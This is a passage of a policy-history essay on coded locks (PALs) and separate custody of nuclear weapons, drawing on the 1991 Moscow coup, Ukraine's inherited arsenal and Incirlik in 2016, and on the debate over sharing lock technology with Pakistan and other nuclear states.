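The Soviet case mostly supports the view that the two measures guard against different dangers. A lock can replace a custodian when a weapon has to be ready too quickly for a custodian to be practical. When weapons did not have to be ready so quickly, the Soviet Union generally wanted both. No dated Soviet decision with a stated reason is public, so historians cannot show that the Soviet Union added locks because separate custody had ended. Soviet engineers might have locked the missiles anyway once the electronics were good enough, or because the Americans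 had done it. There is also no publicly known case of a Soviet crew trying to launch without orders and being stopped by a blocking device, so it is unknown how well the locks prevent unauthorized launches in practice.

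## Who holds the codes, and what happens when a government breaks down

A coded lock can keep a crew from using a weapon only because somebody else has the code. A third view in the dispute over locks and custody is that a lock therefore only moves trust from the crew to the code-holder, and that a state gains something only if the code-holder is more reliable than the crew and stays that way in a crisis. Supporters of locks reply, fairly, that a government can choose and watch a handful of code-holders far more carefully than it can watch thousands of soldiers. But a handful of people are also easier to capture or win over.

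The disagreement is about whether a lock restrains the organization that holds its codes, and whether it still works when the government overseeing that organization collapses. Some evidence exists on both questions, but most of it is incomplete.

### Does a lock restrain the people who keep its codes?

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, had been a missile launch officer in the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and land-based missile forces. He said that the command set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that crews had to confirm this setting as part of their launch checklist until 1977. By his account, the command feared that crews would not have real codes when they needed them.

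The Air Force later disputed this, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, "as claimed by Dr. Bruce Blair". But Blair had described how the code was set, and the Air Force denied only that anyone had enabled a missile with it. No crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so the statement could be true whatever the dials were set to. The Air Force did not deny that the checklist contained such an item or that the command chose the code. To settle the matter, it would have to say what the code was in, for example, 1975, or at least that it was secret from the crews.

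Blair is a good witness because he worked with the equipment, but he is almost the only one. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, accepts his story and adds that real code numbers came into use after Blair went to Congress, but this probably isn't independent confirmation. Bellovin also points out that the coded switches on missiles in the United States were meant to control the launch crews. Senior officers had access to the code numbers, so the switches did not restrain them. This point matters more here, and it does not depend on whether the codes were set to zeros.

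If Blair is right, the lock restrained nobody for years because the crews also knew the code. If he is wrong and the code was secret, the lock restrained the crews but not the command above them. Some people inside the command had worried about that. General Horace Wade, who served under General Thomas Power when Power led the Strategic Air Command, recalled that Power could under certain conditions have launched the force: "it was in his hands, and he knew it." A lock would not have stopped Power if his own headquarters held the codes.

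A government could answer the objection by giving the codes to a separate organization that has its own chief and no weapons. This would apply separate custody to codes instead of warheads. It would keep most of the speed of a lock, because a code can be sent faster than a convoy can deliver warheads. It would also bring back some of the vulnerability of separate custody, because the custodian's headquarters would be another target for an enemy.

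American missile submarines went without external control for much longer. Until about 1997, their crews were physically able to launch without a message from shore, although procedure required the captain and the executive officer to agree that an order was genuine and other crew members to take part. Now the crew needs a combination that arrives with the launch order.

No submarine crew is known to have attempted an unauthorized launch in those decades, but that record is weaker evidence than it looks that the lock was unnecessary. The Navy had completed roughly 3,000 missile-submarine patrols by the early 1990s. If the risk of an attempt had been 1 in 10,000 per patrol, the chance of seeing none would have been about 74 percent. At 1 in 1,000, a risk no government would accept, it would have been about 5 percent. The clean record therefore rules out a very high risk but is little evidence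 against a moderately high one. For the same reason, the clean record of locked weapons is no better proof that the locks were needed.

Britain considered locks but rejected them. According to government papers that the BBC reported in 2007, Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, urged the defense secretary to adopt PALs in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. That objection mostly expressed professional pride, although the navy did know its officers. The better argument is the one General Lemnitzer had made about American troops: an enemy that destroyed London would also disarm any submarine that needed a code from there. British submarines instead carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government is gone. Britain chose to trust the crew because it thought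 the code-holder was more likely to fail than the crew was.

Coded locks cannot stop the lawful leader, because that leader's order releases the codes. In 2024, official guidance reaffirmed the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with that authority. Wellerstein adds that the military did not appear to have a formal procedure for dealing with an insistent president. In the Los Angeles Times' *Crisis in the Kremlin* (1991), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky said "there are no safeguards in any country" if the top leadership becomes desperate.

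### Greece and Turkey, 1974

In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by the military government in Athens. Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO, came close to war, and both had American nuclear weapons on their soil. As elsewhere in NATO, American detachments held the weapons, and the United States controlled any release codes.

Twelve years after Kennedy's order, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons still had no PALs. Fitting PALs to the rest took two more years. For a weapon without a lock, the only barriers were the American guards and whatever the host government would lose by attacking them. Unlike a lock, custody also allowed the Americans to remove bombs from allied alert aircraft and return them to storage, which they reportedly did.

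Public accounts do not establish which weapons in the two countries had locks, or what kind, and there is no sign that either government planned to seize any weapons. The episode is therefore better evidence of what worried Washington than of what prevented a seizure. Officials had been told since 1962 that locks would deal with this danger, but in the crisis they still had to rely on the guards.

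### Moscow, August 1991

At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, 1991, the three officers looking after Mikhail Gorbachev's command terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", lost all contact with him and with Moscow. They were in a flat near his holiday house in Crimea. Generals apparently loyal to the leaders of a coup had cut the lines, and a KGB general ordered the officers to stay where they were and keep quiet. The terminal did not work again until Gorbachev was back in Moscow early on August 22. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* bases this account on interviews by Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup.

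Missile crews had the weapons throughout, and the General Staff had the most important codes, which unlocked the missiles. The briefcase could send only a code authorizing a strike. Blair (1992), in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R*, confirms that the General Staff held the codes for the blocking devices. It was supposed to release them only on the defense minister's direction, which in turn required the president's. Stepankov concluded that the generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces, with or without the president. When a duty officer at the General Staff learned after five o'clock that Gorbachev's terminal was dead, he asked someone to look into it and went home, so he seems to have taken the same view.

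Accounts differ on how many terminals it took to authorize a launch. Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space program, told the Los Angeles Times that the chief of staff could launch by merging Gorbachev's codes with those of the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov. A later report in Time described three terminals, any two of which could authorize a launch. If that was already true in 1991, then Yazov, who was one of the plotters, could have bypassed Gorbachev by combining his own terminal with the one held by General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff.

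Outsiders were unsure which side Moiseyev was on. The *Los Angeles Times* first called him a supporter of the coup, then printed a correction because American officials had received conflicting reports. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, which made all three briefcases useless. He had an obvious motive to say so once the coup had failed, and there seems to be no other evidence for it. If he was telling the truth, a single general had shut every political leader out of the system. That may have been the safest thing to do that week, but a system that allows it depends heavily on who the general is.

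Blair judged that the command system had been "compromised and degraded" but had kept strict control against unauthorized use. He credited much of this to Soviet design, which put tighter checks on higher levels because a rogue leader could do more damage than a rogue crew. But he accepted that no such system could handle widespread collusion at the top. The coup came close to this, since the plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB. Automation had also given top leaders more power. Blair said during the coup that a system from the early 1980s let them fire some missiles remotely, without a crew. Such a system removes the risk of a disloyal crew, but also the chance that a loyal crew will refuse an order from plotters.

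Sagdeyev was less worried about tactical weapons, because their warheads were generally stored away from the launchers. The plotters would also have needed the custodians' help to use them.

There may have been no attempted launch to stop during the coup. The plotters wanted to keep the Soviet Union together, and no public evidence suggests that they considered using a nuclear weapon. The coup shows who could have blocked or allowed a launch, but it did not test the locks.

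### Ukraine's inherited missiles

The coup's failure led Ukraine to declare independence within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world on its territory. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about a thousand cruise missiles, and nearly 2,900 tactical weapons. Other counts of the cruise missiles go as low as 588.

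Ukraine was also better placed than any other successor state to defeat the locks. It had the factory that made one of its two types of missile, a design bureau for missile guidance in Kharkiv, and the plant that had built Soviet locks. Kazakhstan, which inherited the fourth-largest arsenal, had no missile industry and could not count on its missile officers, most of whom were Slavs.

The codes stayed in Moscow. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed to keep a single command, with launch authority held by Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. Yeltsin was supposed to decide jointly with the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone link. Norris described this as a veto for the other three, but it was a promise that no device enforced. The next month, Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin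 had already signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency.

Ukraine's first technical aim was to be able to stop a launch, in effect by adding a lock of its own to Moscow's. A Russian missile fired from Ukrainian soil without Kyiv's consent might have brought retaliation on Ukraine. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) describes a meeting on April 2, 1992, at which President Leonid Kravchuk's defense council discussed a "blocking button". Yakov Aizenberg, who headed the guidance bureau in Kharkiv, said that Ukraine could not build one into the command system unless Russia agreed. A week later parliament called for "technical means" to ensure that nobody fired the missiles from Ukraine.

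By the fall of 1992, according to Blair, Kravchuk could apparently use a cruder veto by cutting communications at the missile army's headquarters in Vinnytsia, through which orders from Moscow normally passed. But Moscow could bypass Vinnytsia in an emergency, so the veto was weak, and it gave Ukraine no way to launch missiles.

Ukraine had more success with the people who looked after the weapons. In February 1992 a regiment of tanker aircraft at the Uzin bomber base refused an order to fly to Russia and declared its loyalty to Kyiv, according to the journalist Mycio, who drove there to see it. In April Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which meant everything except the power to launch. Ukraine paid the support troops, controlled their promotions and asked them to swear a new oath. According to Budjeryn, the bomber crews and many missile units had sworn it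 by mid-1992. The guards at the four central warhead stores had sworn it by mid-1993. The top missile commanders kept their old Soviet oath until early 1994.

These oaths are a serious problem for the case for separate custody. Soviet custodians had controlled the central warhead stores, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them switched allegiance while staying at their posts. In *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, Blair (1993) thought that Ukraine might by then have actual custody of about 670 bomber warheads. He believed that Russian codes still locked them, and that Russia had earlier removed guidance components from the cruise missiles. The officers who held the codes were outside Ukraine, so the custodians' new oaths did not give Ukraine the codes.

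The tactical weapons, by contrast, are evidence for separate custody. Most were stored apart from their launchers, at some of the 38 nuclear support sites that *Soviet nuclear support troops (“mute” troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"* counts in Soviet Ukraine, so Russia could take them away. Kravchuk suspended the shipments in late February 1992, saying that he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. He let them resume in April after he and Yeltsin agreed on a way to check, and the last left by the June deadline. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, a Ukrainian official who had ordered a review of the transfer, told RFE/RL that Russia had been determined to get these weapons out no matter what because they were simple and easy to keep. The older ones also had the worst locks, but all were gone within months, whereas the last strategic warheads left Ukraine four years later.

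Accounts differ on how hard Ukraine tried to gain the ability to launch the weapons. Senior Russian officers told Time magazine that it was "going all out" to break the codes, especially those for cruise missiles and bombs. Time added that there no longer seemed much doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, but this turned out to be wrong. The Russian officers also had a reason to alarm Washington, because American pressure on Kyiv suited them. In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry told Western embassies that the government owned the warheads' components but had refrained from seeking control of the weapons themselves. Budjeryn, who worked in Ukrainian archives, found that leading politicians wanted recognition, compensation and security guarantees, and that very few spoke of a lasting deterrent. One of those few, the retired missile general Volodymyr Tolubko, said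 that such a deterrent would require close cooperation with Russia.

There is no public evidence that Ukrainian engineers made a sustained attempt to defeat the locks, though a small technical program could have left little trace and the politicians may have been discreet.

### How long the locks would have held

Supporters of locks can argue that a lock is useful if it lasts longer than it takes to recover the weapon or settle the dispute, even if someone could eventually get past it. Blair wrote in 1992 that Soviet technical safeguards would work "for only a finite length of time", and that someone with enough time could get past virtually any of them. Recovering a stolen bomb might take days, but settling the status of a new country's arsenal takes years, so Ukraine is a hard test of the argument.

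| Who made the estimate | Time needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blair, summer 1993 | Several months | A usable missile force with new targets, if Russia did not interfere |
| Senior Russian officers, reported by Time | Six months to a year | Deciphering the codes |
| Unnamed Western analysts, reported by Euromaidan Press | 12 to 18 months | Full operational control of the arsenal |

The last figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), which uses it to argue that Ukraine gave up something valuable. All three figures are outsiders' guesses that measure different things, and nobody has published the reasoning behind them. But all three imply that the locks would have delayed Ukraine by a few months to a year and a half but would not have stopped it permanently.

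Settling most of the dispute over Ukraine's warheads took about 25 months after the Soviet Union was dissolved. In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, but its parliament put off ratification. A summit with Russia failed in September 1993 over whether "all" warheads would leave. In November parliament ratified the arms reduction treaty but rejected the commitment to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement reached on January 14, 1994, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the material in the warheads, and the United States would help fund the deal. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that December, when the United States, Britain and Russia signed security assurances in Budapest. The last warheads left in May 1996.

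Ukraine thus had its missiles for longer than the longest estimate. If the locks had been the only obstacle, a determined government could have had working weapons before the deal was signed. Other things must have kept Ukraine from trying, or at least slowed it down.

Ukraine risked war if it tried to take full control of the weapons. Blair's estimate of several months assumed that Russia would not intervene, and he warned that it might use force. Ukraine would also have had to maintain the warheads. Russia in Global Affairs describes their upkeep as a complex operation run from a single center in Moscow, with emergency work done at the factory that made them. That arrangement broke down once Ukraine had taken over the units. A Russian assessment of September 1994, among the papers in National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016),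 gave the warheads a permitted life of 12 years. Those still in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old, according to the assessment, which left them four to seven years at most. Vitaly Kataev, who wrote it, suggested that Moscow stop asking for the warheads, since Ukraine would soon be asking Russia to take them and would have to pay for it. He was writing for the Russian side and may have welcomed that prospect, but Kravchuk was worried about safety too. Ukraine also had hyperinflation and needed loans that Washington could influence, and its foreign ministry expected isolation and sanctions if it kept the weapons.

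Moscow did not rely on the codes alone either. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Russia was considering disabling missiles in the other republics by switching a minor component during routine maintenance. It is unclear whether Russia ever did so, but its interest in the idea suggests it was not fully confident in its locks.

The locks still made an important difference at the start. Without them, Ukraine would have had a working missile force as soon as enough of the crews were loyal to Kyiv. Russia would then have had weeks, at best, to choose between accepting a new nuclear power and attacking one. With the locks in place, Moscow and Washington had time to wait for another summit when one failed, and to wait out a parliament that kept adding conditions. The other pressures kept Ukraine from using that time to defeat the locks.

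The settlement may not have been good for Ukraine. Russia broke its Budapest commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A coded lock can only give people time to negotiate, and it leaves control of the weapon with whoever has the codes.

### Incirlik, July 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base, in southern Turkey, refueled the plotters' fighters, and the authorities soon arrested the base's Turkish commander. They also closed the airspace and cut off outside electricity for about a week, so the American part of the base ran on generators.

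Outside analysts estimated at the time that about 50 American B61 bombs were stored at Incirlik. The United States neither confirms nor denies this. If the estimate was right, American airmen guarded the bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, and Americans held the codes. The bombs were not loaded on aircraft, and the United States had no fighter squadron permanently based there to carry them. Anyone who wanted to use one would have had to get past the guards, the vault and the bomb's coded lock, and then find a suitable aircraft and crew.

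The press documented the arrest and the power cut well. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs, and the plotters had more urgent things to do. The lock would have mattered most if a hostile government had surrounded the base and waited for the guards to give up, which did not happen. Unlike a rebel officer with one night to win, a government that controlled the gates and the electricity could have waited for months, and a lock is least able to withstand someone with that much time.

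### What each case supports

No case shows the effect of the lock alone. In each one, guards, distance, fear of the consequences or a lack of interest in using the weapons could explain much of the result.

| Case | For those who think locks can replace separate custody | For those who think separate custody is still needed | For those who think locks only move trust to the code-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
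| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | Slight support: missing locks added to the alarm | Some support: guards had to protect weapons without locks | Little either way: the codes were in American hands |
| Moscow, 1991 | Little: nobody is known to have tried to launch | Some: stored tactical warheads worried an expert less | Strong: control depended on a few generals whose loyalties were unclear |
| Ukraine, 1991–94 | Strong for the missiles: they stayed unusable as troops changed allegiance | Mixed: stored tactical weapons left quickly, but guards elsewhere changed sides | Some: the locks worked for Moscow because its code-holders stayed in control |
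| Incirlik, 2016 | Little: nobody is known to have reached a lock | Some: guards and vaults kept the bombs away from aircraft | Little: the codes were in American hands |

The location of the code-holders explains much of this pattern. In Greece, Turkey and Ukraine, the codes belonged to a different government from the one that was breaking down or might have seized the weapons. In Moscow, the plotters and the code-holders worked in the same few buildings, and some of the plotters may have held codes themselves. Any state that locks its own weapons on its own soil is in the same position as Moscow.

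## Whether to share lock technology with newer nuclear states

A government that wants coded locks on its nuclear weapons has to build them itself or get help. The United States has the longest experience with these locks, and its officials have argued since the early 1960s over how much of that knowledge to share. Locks might keep an officer or a thief in Pakistan or India from using a weapon without authorization, which the United States could not prevent itself. But sharing them would help weapons programs that the United States had spent decades trying to prevent.

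People who argue about "sharing" lock technology often mean different things by it. They may mean sharing a principle, such as the idea that a lock should disable itself after several wrong codes; a design, which is the detailed engineering of a particular lock; or a device, which is finished hardware fitted to the other country's warhead. An objection that is decisive against sharing a device may have almost no force against sharing a principle.

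### The case for helping

Harold Agnew, who saw in the late 1950s that a coded switch could control who used a weapon and later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, made the broadest case for sharing. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad (2007) for their New York Times report, *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*. He named India, Pakistan, China and even Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and he dismissed as "nonsense" the lawyers' point that the technology was classified. He cared most that the people handling the weapons could not use them without authorization.

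Agnew's argument applies even if the United States neither likes nor trusts the country it helps. An unauthorized launch by an enemy's officer is as dangerous as an authorized one, so a lock on the enemy's weapon protects Americans too. The argument assumes that the country already has the bomb and will keep it, in which case withholding the lock only leaves the bomb without one.

In 1987 the political scientist Dan Caldwell proposed sharing lock technology, drawing on precedent. Four American officers quote him at length in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). By his account, Kennedy's officials noticed that the Soviet Union had not put its missile forces on full alert during the Cuban crisis, and thought this was partly because Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own controls. In December 1962, two months after the crisis, a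 Pentagon official named John McNaughton described the American lock in general terms at a public conference in Michigan. American scientists reportedly explained it to Soviet colleagues in Yugoslavia the next year. A former negotiator told Caldwell that the Americans were ready to say more in 1971, but the Soviet side showed no interest.

Caldwell also thought other nuclear states had their own reasons to want locks. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle, the government ordered a test weapon there to be detonated so that the rebels could not take it. (Caldwell dates the revolt to 1960, but it happened in April 1961.) In China, Defense Minister Lin Biao reportedly tried to overthrow Mao in 1971.

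*Safeguarding the Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals* (Giles, 1993) examines the question for India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which then admitted to having an arsenal. In *No PALs For Paks* (2007), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis ranks this article and Caldwell's as the best arguments for sharing PALs. A government that denies having nuclear weapons cannot easily ask for advice on guarding them, and publicly offering it locks would reveal that the weapons exist.

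The political scientists Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, add that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can make new arsenals less safe, because they deny defiant states access to critical materials. They compare three American responses: condemning the new nuclear state, attacking it, and assisting it. Their case is much more conditional than Agnew's, because the best choice in their models depends on the state's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, on how far its program has gone, and on how firmly the United States opposes any new nuclear state.

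These arguments all assume that a new nuclear state needs the help. Robert Windrem, an NBC producer who co-wrote a book on proliferation, doubts it. In *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007), he says that a country able to build a nuclear weapon can easily make a PAL. He is probably right about a simple coded switch, which American engineers produced quickly. A lock that resists someone with time and tools is harder to make, and the United States was slow to replace its mechanical ones.

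### The case against helping

The objection that has most often prevailed in Washington is that sharing would reveal American designs. A lock built into a weapon's firing circuit is hard to explain fully without explaining the parts around it. Some officials in the Bush administration feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs. This is a strong objection to handing over a design or a device, but a weak one to sharing a principle, since McNaughton disclosed the principle publicly and nobody has shown that this harmed the United States.

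Another objection is that help rewards a country for building the bomb. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, warned that accepting the two as nuclear-weapon states might give others a reason to "blast their way into the ranks". Frketic and colleagues reply that a state decides to build the bomb for security reasons, and at enormous cost, long before anyone offers it a lock. That seems right about the decision to build, but the reward can do harm even if it tempts no other state to build a bomb. The journalist Steve Coll found that some American officials worried that bending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for Pakistan would weaken the case against Iran's nuclear program, which rested on the treaty.

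The most interesting objection is that locks encourage a state to keep its weapons assembled and dispersed by making this seem safe. Frketic and colleagues favor assistance but concede that better safeguards give a government more confidence, which may lead it to accept the risks of greater readiness. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, last updated in 2005, cites a similar remark by an unnamed observer that weapons with PALs are more deployable. At the time, the United States was trying to persuade India and Pakistan not to deploy their weapons.

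The history Caldwell recounts supports this objection more than it supports his proposal. If the Soviet Union held back from a full alert because it did not trust its controls, better controls would have removed a reason for restraint in the most dangerous week of the Cold War. The American buildup in Europe also supports the objection, since it continued as the locks arrived.

How much this matters depends on how far a program has gone. Feaver and Niou distinguish a state that has built weapons but not deployed them from one that has already deployed. A lock might tip the first state's decision to deploy, but it would have less influence on the second. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state has deployed. In his 1992–93 article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver found so little reliable data on new states' command systems that he reasoned from general principles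 instead.

### What the treaty and American law forbid

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains two separate promises by the states it recognizes as nuclear powers. One bars the United States from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". A lock is plainly not a weapon, but whether it amounts to "control" is less obvious. According to the Congressional Research Service, the negotiators were mainly worried about allies gaining a say over American weapons in Europe. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), a study of such arrangements, shows that "control" could mean complete power over a weapon or only a restraining influence. On either meaning, a country that built its own bomb already controls it, so a lock with its own code gives the country nothing that this promise covers.

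The other promise concerns only non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce such a state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them.

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. India first tested in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so the treaty classes both as non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons. Neither has joined the treaty, so neither has promised to refuse help, but the American promise not to give it still applies to them.

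The remaining question is whether a lock helps a country "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon it already has. Stephen Miller of Harvard thought that giving a new nuclear state information about weapons would breach the treaty even if safety were the only motive. Frketic and colleagues quote him and disagree, arguing that the weapons already exist and that a lock serves to prevent their use. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty, called the treaty unclear on this point. The negotiating history somewhat supports Miller, because the drafters meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon.

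The officers' reading works best for a lock added to a finished bomb and is harder to defend when the country is still producing bombs. A senior Pakistani weapons official has described his country's own coded devices as "installed at the time of the manufacture", and help with a part installed during production looks very much like help with manufacture. Publishing a general principle for anyone to read looks least like it.

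American law is a separate obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, a category of secrets that includes the design and fabrication of nuclear weapons and some information about their safety and security. The president may authorize an exchange of weapons data only with a country that has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and only if the exchange is needed to improve that country's ability to design or build them. When Congress wrote this rule, only Britain qualified. The rule is poorly suited to locks because it allows help that improves an ally's weapons but does not clearly allow help meant only to prevent unauthorized use of the weapons of a country that is not an ally. Congress could change the rule, but no single government can change the treaty.

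| Objection | Sharing a principle | Sharing a design | Sharing a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reveals American designs | Very little | Yes | Yes, if the recipient can study it |
| It rewards proliferation | Slightly | Yes | Yes, and most visibly |
| It breaks Article I, for India or Pakistan | Probably not, if published to all | Disputed | Disputed |
| It breaks American secrecy law | Not if unclassified | Probably | Probably |
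| It encourages deployment | Yes, if a good lock results | Yes | Yes |
| The recipient fears sabotage | Hardly | Somewhat | Strongly |

Sharing only principles avoids most of these difficulties, but not the objection about deployment, which applies to any working lock, including one a country invents itself. Sharing principles may also achieve little, since the Congressional Research Service thought that India and Pakistan had probably exhausted the public sources already.

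### France, Russia and China

Apart from its help to Britain, the best-known American nuclear assistance went to France. According to Frketic and colleagues, Henry Kissinger offered it to the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, in 1973. French scientists described what they were considering, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", or "Twenty Questions".

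The Non-Proliferation Treaty was probably not an obstacle, although Sanger and Broad describe it as a potential impediment that Washington had to get around. The treaty's ban on assistance did not cover France, which counted as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested in 1960. Lewis points out that France had not signed the treaty, but its status depended on when it tested. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the program in 1989, gave a better explanation: American law forbade the transfer of Restricted Data, and the method let the Americans avoid saying any of it aloud.

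The method still passed on a lot of information, since twenty honest yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility out of about a million. It therefore came closer to sharing a design than its name suggests, and it required the French to reveal their own designs first. The help also went well beyond safety, to making warheads smaller and missiles better. The French case shows that a determined president can find a way around the law, but it is a poor model for sharing only locks.

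Russia raised fewer legal problems because it was also a nuclear-weapon state, and the danger there was more urgent. Weeks after the coup of August 1991, Spring urged President Bush to send General Colin Powell to Moscow to offer technology to prevent unauthorized use. Most of the help that followed was simpler. Under the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress created that year to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, the United States paid for storage containers, secure rail cars and armored blankets to protect warheads in transit. The Department of Energy also gave ordinary blankets to guards who had been leaving their posts to gather firewood. According to Sanger and Broad, both governments declassified some warhead information so that their scientists could discuss safety and security.

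Much of this help went to weapons that Russia had agreed to retire. The Congressional Research Service notes that it therefore did not raise the question of improving the active arsenal. India and Pakistan had not agreed to retire any weapons, so the same reasoning would not apply to them.

China is the clearest case of a refusal that the treaty did not require. It had tested in 1964 and so had the same legal status as France. The Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share PALs with China because its experts feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked. Some later accounts say China had asked for the locks, but Sanger and Broad, the usual source for the story, report the decision without mentioning a request.

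### American help to Pakistan

The United States debated sharing locks with Pakistan at least twice. After Pakistan's first tests in 1998, the Clinton administration still hoped to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and sharing locks would have meant accepting that it would keep them. The question came up again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials feared that the Taliban or their allies would try to find the bombs. Weapons scientists generally wanted to share the technology, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would be illegal. A legal analysis in 2001 found that helping the weapons program, even by providing protective gear, would violate both the Nonproliferation Treaty and American law.

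The Bush administration settled on a secret program that cost almost $100 million over six years, about one percent of American aid to Pakistan in that period. It paid for fences, surveillance systems, detectors and equipment for tracking nuclear material, and it trained Pakistani personnel in the United States. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, writes that Sandia had trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home to train others. American advice also helped Pakistan set up a program to screen people who work with the weapons. The screening focused less on drinking than the version for Russia had, and more on personal finances and religious attitudes. A training center in Pakistan, due to open in 2007, was still not operating in 2010.

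The $100 million total is uncertain. Sanger and Broad include helicopters and night-vision goggles among the equipment, but the American embassy publicly announced gifts of both, and Lewis could not establish whether the total covered them.

Pakistan's conditions were that it would choose the technology, refuse any intrusion it considered unwarranted, and have its Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, take delivery. The Americans therefore did not know where their equipment went, and a former official told the Times that they could never be sure what they had accomplished.

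Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, whether or not the United States had such a plan, because a good lock resists being taken apart and a buyer cannot easily check what else it does. Pakistan would have had to trust the government that cut off its military aid in 1990 over its nuclear program.

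A design would have eased that fear, because Pakistani engineers could have built the lock themselves and understood every part. But Lewis thinks they may have been just as concerned about giving away their own secrets. In a Pakistani version of "Twenty Questions", they would have had to describe their warheads to the Americans, as the French did.

The Pakistani government's rebuttal appeared within two days of the Times report, in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). The Foreign Office called the story's picture "distorted and exaggerated" and described the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance", within limits that kept Pakistan's own procedures secret. It disputed the program's importance more than its existence, and left open what the "ideas" were about.

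American news organizations disagreed on that point. NBC reported in February 2004 that the United States was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". In November 2007, less than two weeks before the Times published, Windrem wrote for MSNBC that the Americans had provided "technology and training" in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs. The Times reported that the administration had decided it could not share the system. It added that the United States had previously shared "ideas — but not technologies" about such safeguards, but did not say with whom.

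Lewis concluded from the Times account that PAL technology was not shared, though the account may leave open whether ideas were. Windrem told the Columbia Journalism Review that American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how PALs work and the reasoning behind them, and that a former senior CIA official had confirmed the help. If so, the Times account and Windrem's are largely consistent. Americans would have explained the principles, perhaps in some detail, but handed over no locks. Windrem's earlier phrase "technology and training" implied more than these discussions. All of this rests on unnamed officials, who had reason to play up the help if they favored it or play it down if they worried about its legality.

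### What Pakistan built for itself

Pakistan says it has its own locks. General Khalid Kidwai, the first head of the Strategic Plans Division, called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs. By Pakistani accounts, arming an assembled weapon requires entering a secret code, which the authorities issue shortly before use. Lewis doubts that these are PALs in the American sense. He thinks it more likely that crews enter the codes from an aircraft's cockpit or a missile launcher, and that the devices lack the tamper resistance of a modern PAL, which would make them better at restraining a crew than at stopping a thief.

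Officials also describe rules that prevent any one person from operating a weapon, but in 2005 the Congressional Research Service could find no information on whether Pakistan had a two-person rule. It found that several agencies screened key people every two years. The most senior people, including scientists, answered to their own organizations and did not undergo psychological screening. This gap was notable because Pakistan's best-known offender, A. Q. Khan, had run a weapons laboratory.

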